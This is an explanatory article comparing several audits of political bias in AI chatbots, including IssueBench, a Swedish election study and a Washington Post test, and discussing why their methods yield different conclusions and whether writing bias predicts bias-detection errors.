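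Readers seem willing to accept the labels. In a survey of 150 news consumers reported in *Media Bias Detector*, about half trusted the labels "mostly" and another third "somewhat". Trust rose when they learned that people check samples. The share who thought the Wall Street Journal's economic coverage was neutral rose from roughly a quarter before using the site to two thirds afterwards. The paper counts "neutral" as the correct answer because GPT-4o had labelled most of that coverage neutral, so if GPT-4o was wrong, the site misled these readers.

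### Why chatbot audits reach different conclusions

Röttger and colleagues built *IssueBench* from real requests to chatbots. They combined 212 political issues with templates such as "write a blog about", and collected responses from ten models. Even when the prompt was neutral and named only an issue, such as "capitalism", GPT-4o-mini took a consistent side on 111 of the 212 issues, supporting 67 and opposing 44. Some of these positions are uncontroversial, such as its opposition to racism, but it also consistently supported gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans.

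For 20 of the issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the largest model from each family with US voters who had answered similar questions on the website iSideWith. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to +1 (everyone in favour), the models were much closer to Democrats (0.27 away on average) than to Republicans (0.77 away). On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided (−0.04), while the models were clearly opposed (around −0.5). The website's users chose to take part and may not represent voters in general.

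A Swedish audit used the same method and reached a different conclusion. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) translated 77 of the templates and combined them with 107 proposals, most of them from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. Each proposal had a neutral, a positive and a negative version. Six models wrote about 148,000 texts before the September 2026 election. Five of them stayed in the political middle ground and Grok was the exception, according to Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

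All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a center-left party, though Grok was almost as close to the center-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the contrast with the United States reflects Sweden's more left-wing politics. For example, an essay supporting public health care could place a model on the left in the United States but in the center in Sweden.

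That is probably part of the answer, but the method also pulls models' results towards the middle in two ways. First, models tended to agree with whatever the prompt proposed. No model opposed any of the 107 proposals in most of the texts it wrote from neutral prompts, although the list included leaving NATO, lowering taxes and introducing a wealth tax. The neutral wording may have encouraged this, since the paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

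Two proposals on gender show the effect. On a scale from −2 to +2, the models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a progressive proposal, and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. A party that took the progressive side on both (+2 and −2) and a party that took the conservative side on both (−2 and +2) would each be about 2.0 points from these models on average. A model that agrees with proposals from both sides therefore ends up in the middle, regardless of the content of the texts it writes.

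Second, a balanced text scores 0, but the questionnaires recorded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. If a model always wrote balanced texts, its distance from a party would therefore depend only on how strongly the party had answered. It would be 1 point from a party that always chose "agree" or "disagree", and 2 points from one that always chose "completely agree" or "completely disagree". ChatGPT's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its closeness to the Social Democrats and the Center Party may only mean that those parties gave milder answers.

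Differences between models are more informative, because all six had the same prompts and judge. Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. Its texts were also more supportive of deportation for minor offences and of prison sentences for children. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done even better than Llama on the English texts in *IssueBench*. Human coders had not finished a planned check of 540 texts when Bruinsma and colleagues published, so the judge's accuracy in Swedish is unknown.

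### Short answers to direct questions

The Washington Post put political questions to the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's summary of the test, published under the same title. GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-wing arguments in one.

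The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Grok leaned left more often than not, as did Arya, a chatbot that the company Gab markets to conservatives.

ChatGPT's model was therefore the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one, though the tests were only weeks apart. The language and questions differed, and the model versions may have too, but the length limit probably also matters. A 30-word answer has room for only one or two arguments, while a long essay has room for objections. Gemini usually included both sides, so the limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided. But it does mean that the Post measured which arguments a model puts first, while Bruinsma and colleagues measured the balance of a whole text.

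In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test that places people on an economic and a social scale from −10 to +10. GPT-3.5 judged whether each essay agreed with its statement, and its judgments agreed well with the researchers' own ratings of 248 essays (kappa = 0.81). Most models scored on the economic left and the liberal side of the social scale. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored −6.2 on the economic scale and −6.3 on the social scale. But the test's designers chose the zero point, so these scores don't show where the models stand relative to any country's voters.

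| Audit | What the models wrote | Reference point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Texts on named issues | US voters on 20 issues | Closer to Democrats |
| Azzopardi and Moshfeghi | Essays on 62 statements | Zero on the Political Compass | Mostly left and liberal |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Texts on 107 proposals | Eight Swedish parties | Near the middle, Grok further right |
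| Schaul | Answers of up to 30 words | Arguments from each side | Mostly left, Gemini balanced |

The country alone doesn't determine the result. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study that tested models on a questionnaire from the 2022 election and placed them at or left of the center. The models also tended to favor certain parties when asked whom to vote for. A chatbot that writes balanced essays might still recommend the same party to everyone, and that recommendation would matter more to a voter who wanted advice.

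A model's default position is also different from the range of views it will express. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi asked the models to adopt eight extreme political personas and measured how much of the Compass their essays covered. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67%, the widest range of any model, although its default position was clearly left-wing and liberal. Few models argued convincingly for views that were strongly authoritarian or that combined free markets with social liberalism. The Swedish audit asked for ordinary arguments rather than extreme ones. The models followed instructions to support a proposal 83% to 93% of the time and to oppose one at least 97% of the time, so a user who asks for a right-wing opinion piece on a normal topic will usually get one.

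Some audits count political bias together with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, which found that 90% of answers about elections from four chatbots failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure can't show how many answers were biased, or in which direction, because a single poor source was enough for an answer to fail.

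### Neutrality as a condition of government purchases

Since 2025, an executive order signed by President Trump has required AI models that US federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Schaul reports that the order made Democrats fear companies would tilt their models to the right.

Whether a model meets that standard depends on how an agency measures it. On the evidence above, ChatGPT's model might pass a test of long essays but fail a test of short answers. A model that agreed with every proposal might pass a comparison with the parties' positions, though few people would call it neutral. Symmetry tests, which compare a model's answers to matching requests from the left and the right, are closer to measuring what "nonpartisan" means.

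### Whether a lean in writing predicts errors in detection

There is little direct evidence that a newsroom can use a chatbot audit to choose a bias detector. It could if models whose writing leans left also misjudged news in a consistent direction.

*Left, Right, or Center?* tested the same models on labelling articles and on writing slanted summaries, but it mainly compares how well they did each task. Grok was the best at writing slanted summaries but only fourth of the five commercial models at labelling articles. The other four ranked in the same order at labelling as at writing right-wing summaries, which may simply reflect general ability. Neither comparison shows whether a model that leans left when it writes also makes more mistakes on one side's articles.

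A model's political lean when it writes may not match its lean when it detects bias. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, have been tested on both tasks. In Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's audit, GPT-3.5's essays were left-wing and liberal, and Mistral's were liberal and slightly left of center. When Lin and colleagues tested models as bias detectors, GPT-3.5's mistakes suggested a slight lean to the left, but Mistral's suggested a lean to the right. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the studies may have used different versions of Mistral.

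The strongest evidence for a link between how models write about politics and how they label articles comes from an experiment by Feng and colleagues. Training RoBERTa on partisan text changed both its answers to a political questionnaire and its errors as a detector. But RoBERTa doesn't write essays, and even when the same training causes both changes, one may not predict the other. Commercial chatbots also go through further training, which could change how they write about politics without changing how they label articles, or the reverse.

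A proper test would measure both leans in many models, using the same judge for all the writing and human labels for the articles. In a test of only the nine models in *Left, Right, or Center?*, the correlation between the two leans would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. Until someone runs a larger test, a newsroom that wants a fair detector will have to check the detector's errors on articles from each side.
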